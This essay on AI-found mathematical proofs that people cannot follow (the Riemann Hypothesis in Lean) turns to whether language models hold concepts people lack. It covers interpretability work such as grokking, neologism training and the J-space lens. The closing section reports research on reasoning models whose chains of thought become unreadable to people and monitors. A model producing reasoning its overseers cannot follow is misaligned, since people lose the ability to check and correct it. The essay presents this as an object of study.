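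An earlier case is the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. If it were false, there would be a smallest map, with the fewest countries, that needed a fifth colour. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that it could contain none, because any map containing one could be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps could. The smallest map therefore can't exist. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

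In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour proof changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, he thought, a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person could check all of it. The four-colour proof was not surveyable, so people who accepted it were relying partly on an experiment with a machine. He compared them to Martians who trust a mathematical genius called Simon. At first Simon writes out his proofs. Later he only reports that he has checked a result himself and that the proof is too long to include, and the other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification.

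Proofs by people can also be too long to check with confidence. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to stack equal spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees said after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to have a computer check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) calls a proof checked this way a formal proof, and his examples include the four-colour theorem.

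### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathematicians have since used it to build a shared library called Mathlib. Lean's elaborator, a large part of the system, translates what people or AI systems write into a minimal logical language. The kernel, which is much smaller, checks the translation step by step.

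In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose *f* is a proof that every number divisible by 6 is even, and *a* is a proof that 18 is divisible by 6. If the writer applies *f* to *a*, the kernel checks that *a* is the kind of proof *f* requires and accepts the result as a proof that 18 is even. If *a* proved that 18 is divisible by 9 instead, the kernel would reject the step, even though 18 is even.

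The kernel checks each step using only that step and what it depends on, so it doesn't need the plan of the proof or the purpose of the step. A longer proof only takes longer to check.

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Users can guard against bugs by exporting a proof and running it through several checkers by different programmers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also created a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. Trusting Lean is better justified than trusting Simon, because anyone with a large enough computer can recheck a Lean proof with a different program, whereas the Martians had only Simon's word.

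### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one its writer intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone mistakenly enters it as: for every even *n* above 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that, if *p* and *q* are prime, then *p* + *q* = *n*.

This is trivial to prove by choosing *p* = 4. Since 4 is not prime, the condition after "if" is false, and an "if A, then B" statement counts as true whenever A is false. The kernel would accept the proof, but nobody would learn anything about Goldbach's conjecture from it. The writer should have required *p* and *q* to be prime and to add up to *n*.

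Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends testing AI-generated code before believing it. According to Xataka's summary, the tests check whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

Even if the code passes all four tests, an accompanying paper may still be wrong, because the kernel checks only the code and the paper may contain a different argument.

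### From Navier–Stokes to the quasi-Riemann result

This happened with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Finding a scenario in which the equations break down would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof that they can break down, along with Lean code that compiled. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, the company ran about 10,000 AI agents on the problem for 88 hours.

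Mathematicians believed the proof but complained that it taught them little. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University objected that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place contributes to another. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, so his complaint was about the exposition, not about concepts beyond human reach.

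On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians who had spent weeks on the paper were studying an argument that Lean had not checked, and they could understand it completely without understanding the proof that Lean did check.

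That month OpenAI also released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena notes that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no code, because of a sign error. One 49-page paper proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on the hypothesis horribly written, and a few weeks later said he had summarised the argument in half a page.

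On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Outsiders cannot read any of the proof's 1,147 pages, which OpenAI has kept private while five physicists decide what to do with them.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the function

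ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

The sum has a value only for some values of *s*, but mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of *s* is ½. These zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. For example, there are 5,761,455 primes below 100 million, and the estimate is too high by 754. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point cannot exceed about 7,300, and similar limits hold for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

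On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's language model. He released a four-page note and about 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no proof in ordinary mathematical prose. He claimed that the code also proves the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admitted that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

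In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof the next day. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted that file, including nanoda, which took 28 minutes.

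The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of something being wrong at approximately zero, according to Xataka. The proof therefore establishes the theorem, but when the communities issued their statement, nobody could explain why the proof worked.

Meanwhile, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, had published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo of Stanford, who also claims to prove the generalised version. Vakil says the work was entirely human. Experts can read Masullo's argument, but Superinteressante reports that many are waiting to judge it because an earlier attempt of his failed. With Alpöge's proof, they were sure of the result but had no argument to read.

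### The ideas recovered so far

Claude has also helped shorten the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that both prove the same results as the original and have passed independent checks.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea as constructing objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and lies between minus a million and a million must be 0.

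The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used around 1970 on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions of an equation in a finite number system, Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions. If each solution accounts for 20 of them, there are at most 50 solutions.

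Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. The new proof imitates repetition with theta lifts, established operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where this might succeed. Claude proposed chaining together √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million.

Superinteressante quotes the Fields medallist Terence Tao as saying that the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures that connects distant areas of mathematics. In March, Tao had predicted that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador concludes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can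 yet tell, though he is not a mathematician and based his map of the proof on automated analysis. Tao's second possibility seems closer to what happened. If so, the proof would be non-human knowledge in the weaker sense that Schut and colleagues allow for AlphaZero's plans, a combination of familiar concepts that people had not found.

An earlier result supports the same conclusion. In August, Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that more than two thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, where all of them would lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) reports that both key ingredients of the proof had been known for more than two decades, and uses papers by Enrico Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu to give a new proof of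 a closely related result. Ye asks whether someone could have combined the ingredients 26 years before Claude did.

People do not yet have a complete, readable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI, left 13 hypotheses unproved at a central step. AI systems wrote much of two other expositions, which run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. No one has independently reviewed either in full.

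On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which derives the hypothesis from an estimate for a sum over certain primes. She states that she does not derive one of the bounds this estimate needs, and proving the estimate could still take hundreds of pages. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) nonetheless presented the note as the accessible version that everyone was waiting for.

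### What a shorter proof shows

The mathematician Daniel Litt distinguishes proofs that are badly explained from proofs too complex to understand in a lifetime. The proof in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann paper seems to be of the first kind, if half a page can convey its argument. But that half page is a summary for specialists, who can fill in the details only because they already know the methods it mentions.

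Most of the length of the Riemann code was also unnecessary. At one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need about 24 years to read 17.4 million lines and about five weeks to read 76,000. The original may have been long partly because Claude explored many approaches without looking for the shortest. Formal code is also generally long. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that 7,654 pages of an algebra reference work became about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, 17.4 million lines would correspond to about 8,300 pages. Alpöge said on 23 November that he had been joking when he mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages.

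A proof can become shorter without becoming clearer. The version that Sernau and colleagues intended for readers is four times as long as their most compact one. Software can also shorten a proof without anyone understanding it, by deleting steps and rerunning the checker to see whether the rest still holds. The result might bring readers no closer to the main idea.

The reduction shows that the theorem did not require a proof as long as the first version. The 17 million lines reflected one way of writing a proof, so they could not establish that the Riemann Hypothesis is too complex for people. The shorter version doesn't establish that people can understand it, because 76,000 lines that depend on Mathlib could still contain an argument too intricate for anyone to hold in mind.

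Some theorems have no short proofs. Suppose a program could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. Another program could then decide whether a statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement, so no program can calculate such a maximum. There must therefore be fairly short statements whose proofs are all unsurveyable, because even the shortest would take more than a lifetime to read. Nobody has shown that any of the 2026 theorems is one of these.

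### Human definitions, unfolded

The Riemann code is written entirely in a language that people designed. Any new concept in it must be defined using earlier definitions, which lead back to Mathlib and finally to a few axioms. Everything in the proof can be translated, because the code already expresses it in human terms.

However, a definition in human terms may still be impossible to grasp. Suppose a file starts with one basic term and adds 30 definitions, each using the previous term twice. Anyone can read the 30 definitions, but if they fully expand the last one, the basic term appears 2³⁰ times, or about a billion. People cope with layered definitions in ordinary mathematics by learning to use a word like "integral" without expanding its definition. They learn what it is for, what examples look like and which results involve it.

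A machine could in principle write a series of definitions, each built on earlier ones, in which none of the intermediate terms had a use that a person could learn. People could translate each line but could not grasp the whole. To find out whether a machine has done this, mathematicians would have to look for a new definition that many steps of a proof depend on, and then try to describe what it is for. Nobody seems to have reported such a definition in the Riemann code. The accounts published so far use elliptic curves, theta functions and other ideas that number theorists already had.

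The code also doesn't record why Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison fits in this respect, because Go players could see the move but not what led the program to choose it. Claude's networks may have used unfamiliar features to choose the chain, but mathematicians can check and study the chain without identifying those features.

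### Whether a certificate is knowledge

If nobody understands a verified proof, it is unclear whether mathematicians know the theorem. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in supporting science, and a formal proof provides both. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who doubts that the AI-generated proof is mathematics at all. She compares it to reaching the top of Everest in a helicopter, which would be a triumph for helicopters but have nothing to do with mountaineering.

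Cheng's comparison is about the activity of doing mathematics. A passenger in the helicopter has not climbed the mountain, but she can still see whether there is a flag on the summit. Similarly, a verified proof would give people who trust the checkers good grounds for believing the Riemann Hypothesis, even if nobody had done the mathematics that usually leads to such a belief.

They can also use it. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a quick test for prime numbers that tries one "base" after another. If the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis is true, any number *n* that is not prime will fail for some base up to 2(ln *n*)², a limit Eric Bach proved. For a 100-digit number, a computer would have to try at most about 106,000 bases. The hypothesis had not been proved, but if the generalised result in Alpöge's code holds, a programmer can rely on this guarantee without knowing what theta lifts are. Other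 primality tests were already certain without the hypothesis, but many theorems in number theory assume it, and they would no longer depend on an unproved conjecture.

Long before 2026, mathematicians also relied on proofs they had not followed. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* notes that specialists in one area can often barely understand the summaries of papers in another. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, wanted to be sure of one of his own proofs, but nobody else knew the field well enough to confirm it, so he turned to people who used Lean. He had written the proof, though, and could say what it was for. Similarly, Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that an Anthropic model put into Lean in September followed a human exposition from 1995. Number theorists who find the code unreadable can read the exposition instead.

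In November, no one could explain the main steps. Tao uses "penumbra" for the insight that comes with a proof when a person finds it. Someone who has spent months on a problem has learned why other approaches failed, which steps are essential, and which are technical details. Tao writes that machine-generated proofs can pass every check and still lack this insight. He divides mathematical work into generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting the community to digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. In his view, AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the rest on their own.

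AI systems can at least help with explanation. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model for the new ideas and overall picture of an AI-written paper, then tries to fill in the details himself, rather than reading the paper directly. This works only if the model can explain the important ideas in terms a number theorist understands. When it works, it is evidence that those ideas can be translated into terms people understand.

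Others worry that the later stages will not keep up. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but warn that a rush to formalise everything is more likely to do lasting damage than good. They want a large, coordinated effort that would help mathematicians explore and discover.

Mathematicians usually show that they have understood a proof by using its method to prove something else. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the Riemann argument to another family of functions. An independent check confirmed that the Lean code compiles and that it assumes three outside theorems as axioms, but people still have to check that these match the published theorems. If the extension holds, the method is general enough to reuse. But Axiom uses AI agents to write Lean, so the extension would not by itself show that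 any person had understood the method.

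## Language models: concepts that human words do not fit

Language models such as Claude could hold concepts that people lack, even though they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Human concepts do help them predict that text. For example, a model that predicts the next word of a recipe does better if it sorts ingredients roughly as cooks do. But training rewards a correct prediction however the model arrives at it, so a model could also write ordinary sentences using distinctions that no writer had in mind. In a simple case, a small network of the same type learned to add numbers by a method that nobody had taught it.

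### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 plus 50 makes 37. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to almost 100%, so by then it must have learned a general method.

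*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network that added numbers modulo 113 by placing them on a circle and rotating around it. The paper contrasts this with the guess that a network would place the numbers along a line and slide along it, like a slide rule. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

A clock face works the same way with 12 numbers. Each number has an angle of 30° per hour, measured clockwise from the top, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding 9 and 5 means adding their angles, which gives 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, and the hand points to 2.

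The network has no hand to turn, so it works with the position of the hand's tip, given by a cosine (how high it is) and a sine (how far to the right). Two formulas from school trigonometry combine the positions:

height = cos 270° · cos 150° − sin 270° · sin 150° = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

distance to the right = sin 270° · cos 150° + cos 270° · sin 150° = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

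A hand with its tip at that position points to 2. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the hand. The answer 2 gets 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 numbers around the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several circles, with the numbers going round each at a different speed. Suppose a second clock turns 150° for each hour instead of 30°. It also gives the answer 2 a score of 1, but it gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 a total of 2, while the next-highest totals, for 12 and 4, are only 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds.

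They checked this account by changing the network. Removing the five speeds from its calculations made its answers no better than guessing, while removing the other 95% of possible speeds slightly improved them. The cosine formula also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

The training examples contained no sines or cosines, and people don't add up a bill this way. The method did not come from people, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow it. The researchers needed to know trigonometry to recognize it, though, and a similar network shows what can happen when researchers use the wrong mathematics.

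Networks can also learn to multiply and take the remainder. When researchers analysed these networks in terms of the same circles, every speed seemed to matter at once, and the method looked different from addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the tool produced this impression. Take remainders after division by 7. Every number from 1 to 6 is then a power of 3:

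| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

We can multiply 2 by 4 by adding their powers, 2 and 4, to get 6, and then looking up 3⁶. The answer is 1, which is correct because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. This turns multiplication into addition on a clock with six hours. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by their powers, they could see that only a few speeds mattered and that the network's units fell into tidy groups. Until then, these networks had seemed to use a less intelligible method because people had listed the numbers in an unhelpful order.

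An explanation of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that networks trained in different settings learn different mechanisms for the same sums, and that some designs use far more frequencies than others. It proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies these mechanisms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi extrapolate from successes like these to the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that without it, explaining networks by their mechanisms would be intractable. That is a good reason for researchers to work as if the principle were true, but it is not evidence for the principle. The clock network is some evidence, but it was a favourable case because it had only 12,769 possible inputs and mathematicians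 had worked out the theory long before. Researchers have no comparable theory of what a model should compute when it writes a letter of condolence.

### The case for new words

Where no existing theory describes what people find in a model, they may have to name it themselves. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models need new shared words. They assume that models categorize things differently from people even where the two seem to agree. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a separate name for its concept, such as "sentiment" with a small *M* for machine. The unfamiliar name would remind researchers to check where the unit's concept differs from what they mean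 by sentiment, instead of assuming that the two are the same.

They also think words impose a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be used, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. A complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind losing pieces" is almost too general.

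Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but they object that the description might be long and cumbersome. For example, someone who had to describe a house each time she wanted to mention one would find it hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses.

The title of their paper is therefore stronger than their argument requires. If a long description is always possible, no machine concept is untranslatable. Some concepts could still be too much for a person to grasp if their descriptions ran to thousands of pages, and a short name alone would not fix that. As the three researchers say, being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. For example, a patient can use the name of his illness correctly for years without understanding the illness.

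### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues put the proposal into practice in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and initially gave the word the list of numbers that the model stores for a neutral word such as "accurate". They then trained only the new word's list, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

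For each concept they used 2,100 examples. Each consisted of a question, the request "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, an answer that displayed the concept, and one of the model's usual answers. Gradient descent adjusted the new word's numbers to make the answer that displayed the concept more likely than the usual one. The examples contained no definition of the word, so the model had to learn its meaning from how it was used.

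The researchers measured success on new questions as

share of gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers for the "single-sentence" concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, shortening Gemma's answers to about two sentences.

They then asked the model what the word meant. Sometimes they asked for synonyms, and sometimes they asked twelve open questions, such as what answers of this kind are like, and had a stronger model condense the replies into one description. A model can produce a fluent definition that has nothing to do with how it uses a word, so the researchers replaced the new word in the request with each synonym or description and measured the answers again.

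| Concept in the training answers | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked about as well as the word itself, but the score of 127% for wrong answers is a reason for caution. That description told the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters, leave sentences incomplete and add spelling mistakes. Following those instructions produces wrong answers, but of a different kind from a plausible wrong date for the Battle of Waterloo. The test checks only whether a description produces the behaviour the researchers chose to measure, so two descriptions with different meanings can both pass.

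The descriptions also may not come from any access Gemma has to its own workings. Gemma answered the twelve questions with the new word in the request, so its replies could display the concept. The researchers suspect that the stronger model sometimes just detected the concept in how the replies were written, for instance when they were full of "like".

Other experiments give somewhat better evidence that models have access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted the representation of a known concept in a model and asked whether it noticed anything. In some conditions the models detected the planted concept and named it correctly, which they could not have done by reading their own earlier text. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers switch parts of it on and off, much as surgeons talk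 to patients during brain operations. A false explanation would then be harder to keep up, because the researchers could compare it with the effects of each change.

### A "lack" answer

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, the list included "lack". This seemed wrong to them, but they tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer". Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training answers. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was more or less a list of three ingredients and an instruction to repeat. They made the same request to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never been trained on the new word, and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

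The researchers use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to people but have the same effect on a model. A milder example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap towards flattery.

This is an odd use of a word, but the concept behind it, a short answer, is ordinary. At most, the experiment found an unfamiliar way to convey a familiar concept. It could not have found much else, because the researchers chose short answers as the target before they began.

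It is harder to say whether the link between "lack" and brevity is an accident. The link carried over to Gemini, so it isn't specific to one model, but both models come from Google and may share training material or methods. Not every strange request shortens answers. Another of Gemma's suggestions, "record", left them as long as before, while "text" closed 60% of the gap.

People might also understand "lack" better than the researchers assumed. A waiter asked for "a lack answer" about the soup would probably be puzzled, then say something brief, because an answer that lacks things is short. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of which words were related. We can't be confident that only machines understand the synonym until someone has tried the same request on a few hundred people, as Zhou and Firestone did with pictures that only computers were supposed to recognise.

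Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B, a model from a different company, and got results that looked even more alien. They trained a word for answers suited to young schoolchildren. When asked to describe such answers, the model sometimes produced made-up words of its own, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It defined the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand.

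During training, the new word had appeared only in requests, never in answers. The researchers think the model was about to produce the new word itself but, not having been trained to do so, put together nonsense from other pieces. Hewitt and colleagues had prevented their model from producing the new word, which may be why they did not report similar made-up words. A made-up word is therefore poor evidence of a concept without a human name, particularly when the model then defines it in plain English.

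In a direct comparison, plain English also captured these concepts about as well as the new words did, or better. In the Mistral experiment, a new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the written instruction used to produce the training answers closed 94.8%. For the children's answers, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%.

One concept in the work of Hewitt and colleagues came closer to being a machine's own concept. They trained a new word to mean answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. People can state that definition, but it refers to Gemini's probabilities and doesn't describe what the answers are like. Gemma met the target 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the researchers showed it five examples instead. The word partly conveyed brevity, since 63% of these answers also counted as short,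 but it conveyed more than that. When the researchers asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, only 4% were short, yet 24% still met the target for likelihood, compared with 11% with examples.

A stronger experiment would begin with a feature that nobody can name. Researchers could train a word for it, ask the model to define the word, and check that the definition works in place of the word. They could then ask people to sort new texts using the definition. If the definition reliably controlled the model but was useless to every reader, it would be a much better candidate for an alien concept than "lack".

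### What a model can put into words

Asking a model for definitions works only for what it can report. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic measured how much that is. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from the question of which parts of a representation make a model likely to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose a layer has two units. If a small increase in the first raises the final score for "spider" by half as much, and a small increase in the second lowers it by a fifth as much, the direction for "spider" is (0.5, −0.2), and a representation of (4, 5) scores 1. The researchers calculated such effects across a thousand texts and averaged them:

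*J* = average of ( change in a final representation / small change in this layer's representation )

Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to say the word. The method gives every token in the vocabulary a direction. The researchers call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of effects. They call the part of a representation that can be rebuilt from a few of these directions its J-space component. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

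In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the component's directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. But they strongly affect what the model can report. The researchers split the representation of a concept, such as a particular sport, into the parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped one part at a time for the corresponding part of another concept. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the outside part was swapped by an equal amount, even though the outside part held about 93% of the variation.

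The J-space also carries unspoken steps in reasoning. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and "spider" is active in its middle layers although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that without its J-space, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success on multi-step problems fell to almost zero.

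This leaves over 90% of the activity in a part that the model cannot readily put into words. That figure measures the amount of activity, not the number of concepts, so it does not show that 90% of the model's concepts are alien. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so an ordinary concept with a longer name, such as "contributory negligence", can fall outside the J-space. The researchers regard the lens as approximate and incomplete.

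Their experiments also show that some of what lies outside the J-space is easy for people to describe. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so some other part of its activity was representing the language with the ordinary concept of Spanish.

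In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right places, while no number words were active in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly. So the model could have the same information in a form it can put into words during one task but not during another.

People have plenty of unspoken knowledge like this. English speakers say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus", and most of them couldn't state the rule they follow, though a linguist could. The lens measures only whether a model can report a concept, which is a separate matter from whether a person can understand it.

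### Features that nobody has named

Researchers can study the rest from outside, with sparse autoencoders like those used on protein models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the two methods and finds that only a small fraction of autoencoder features line up with the J-space. Most of the others deal with grammar and low-level bookkeeping. These are roughly the kinds of things one would expect a writer to do without comment, and people have words for many of them.

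Autoencoders also miss part of every representation they rebuild. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, examined the missing part. A linear formula could predict about half of it from the original representation, so much of it is not random noise. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that adding more features of the same kind will not recover everything. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used a related method to trace how a model reached its answers, and reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

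The remainder could contain concepts that people have no words for. It could also consist of familiar concepts stored in a form that autoencoders handle badly, since these methods assume that a representation is a sum of a few directions. The multiplication network looked unintelligible for the same kind of reason. These features remain unexplained until someone finds a better arrangement of the numbers or a good argument that none exists.

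### Written reasoning under reinforcement learning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to give people an easier way to understand them. The written reasoning helps the model reach its answer. When Anthropic's researchers removed much of the J-space, Claude did considerably better on school mathematics problems if it could write down its steps than if it had to answer at once, presumably because the text stored what the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

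Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results, often just for a correct final answer. A reward for the answer alone does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. When the company added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read, but performance dropped slightly.

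Arun Jose compared a range of models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Many of those trained in this way produced passages that neither people nor other models could follow, and then gave a perfectly clear final answer. The problem was worse on harder questions. Claude models were an exception, so reinforcement learning does not make it inevitable. (All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.)

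Jose also found that models did much worse when they had to work only from the readable parts of their reasoning, which suggests that the strange passages contributed something. But when a model made several attempts at the same question, the less readable attempts were not more often correct. The passages could be a private shorthand, or habits that training never penalised and that the model now depends on, like a speaker who loses her thread if stopped from saying "um".

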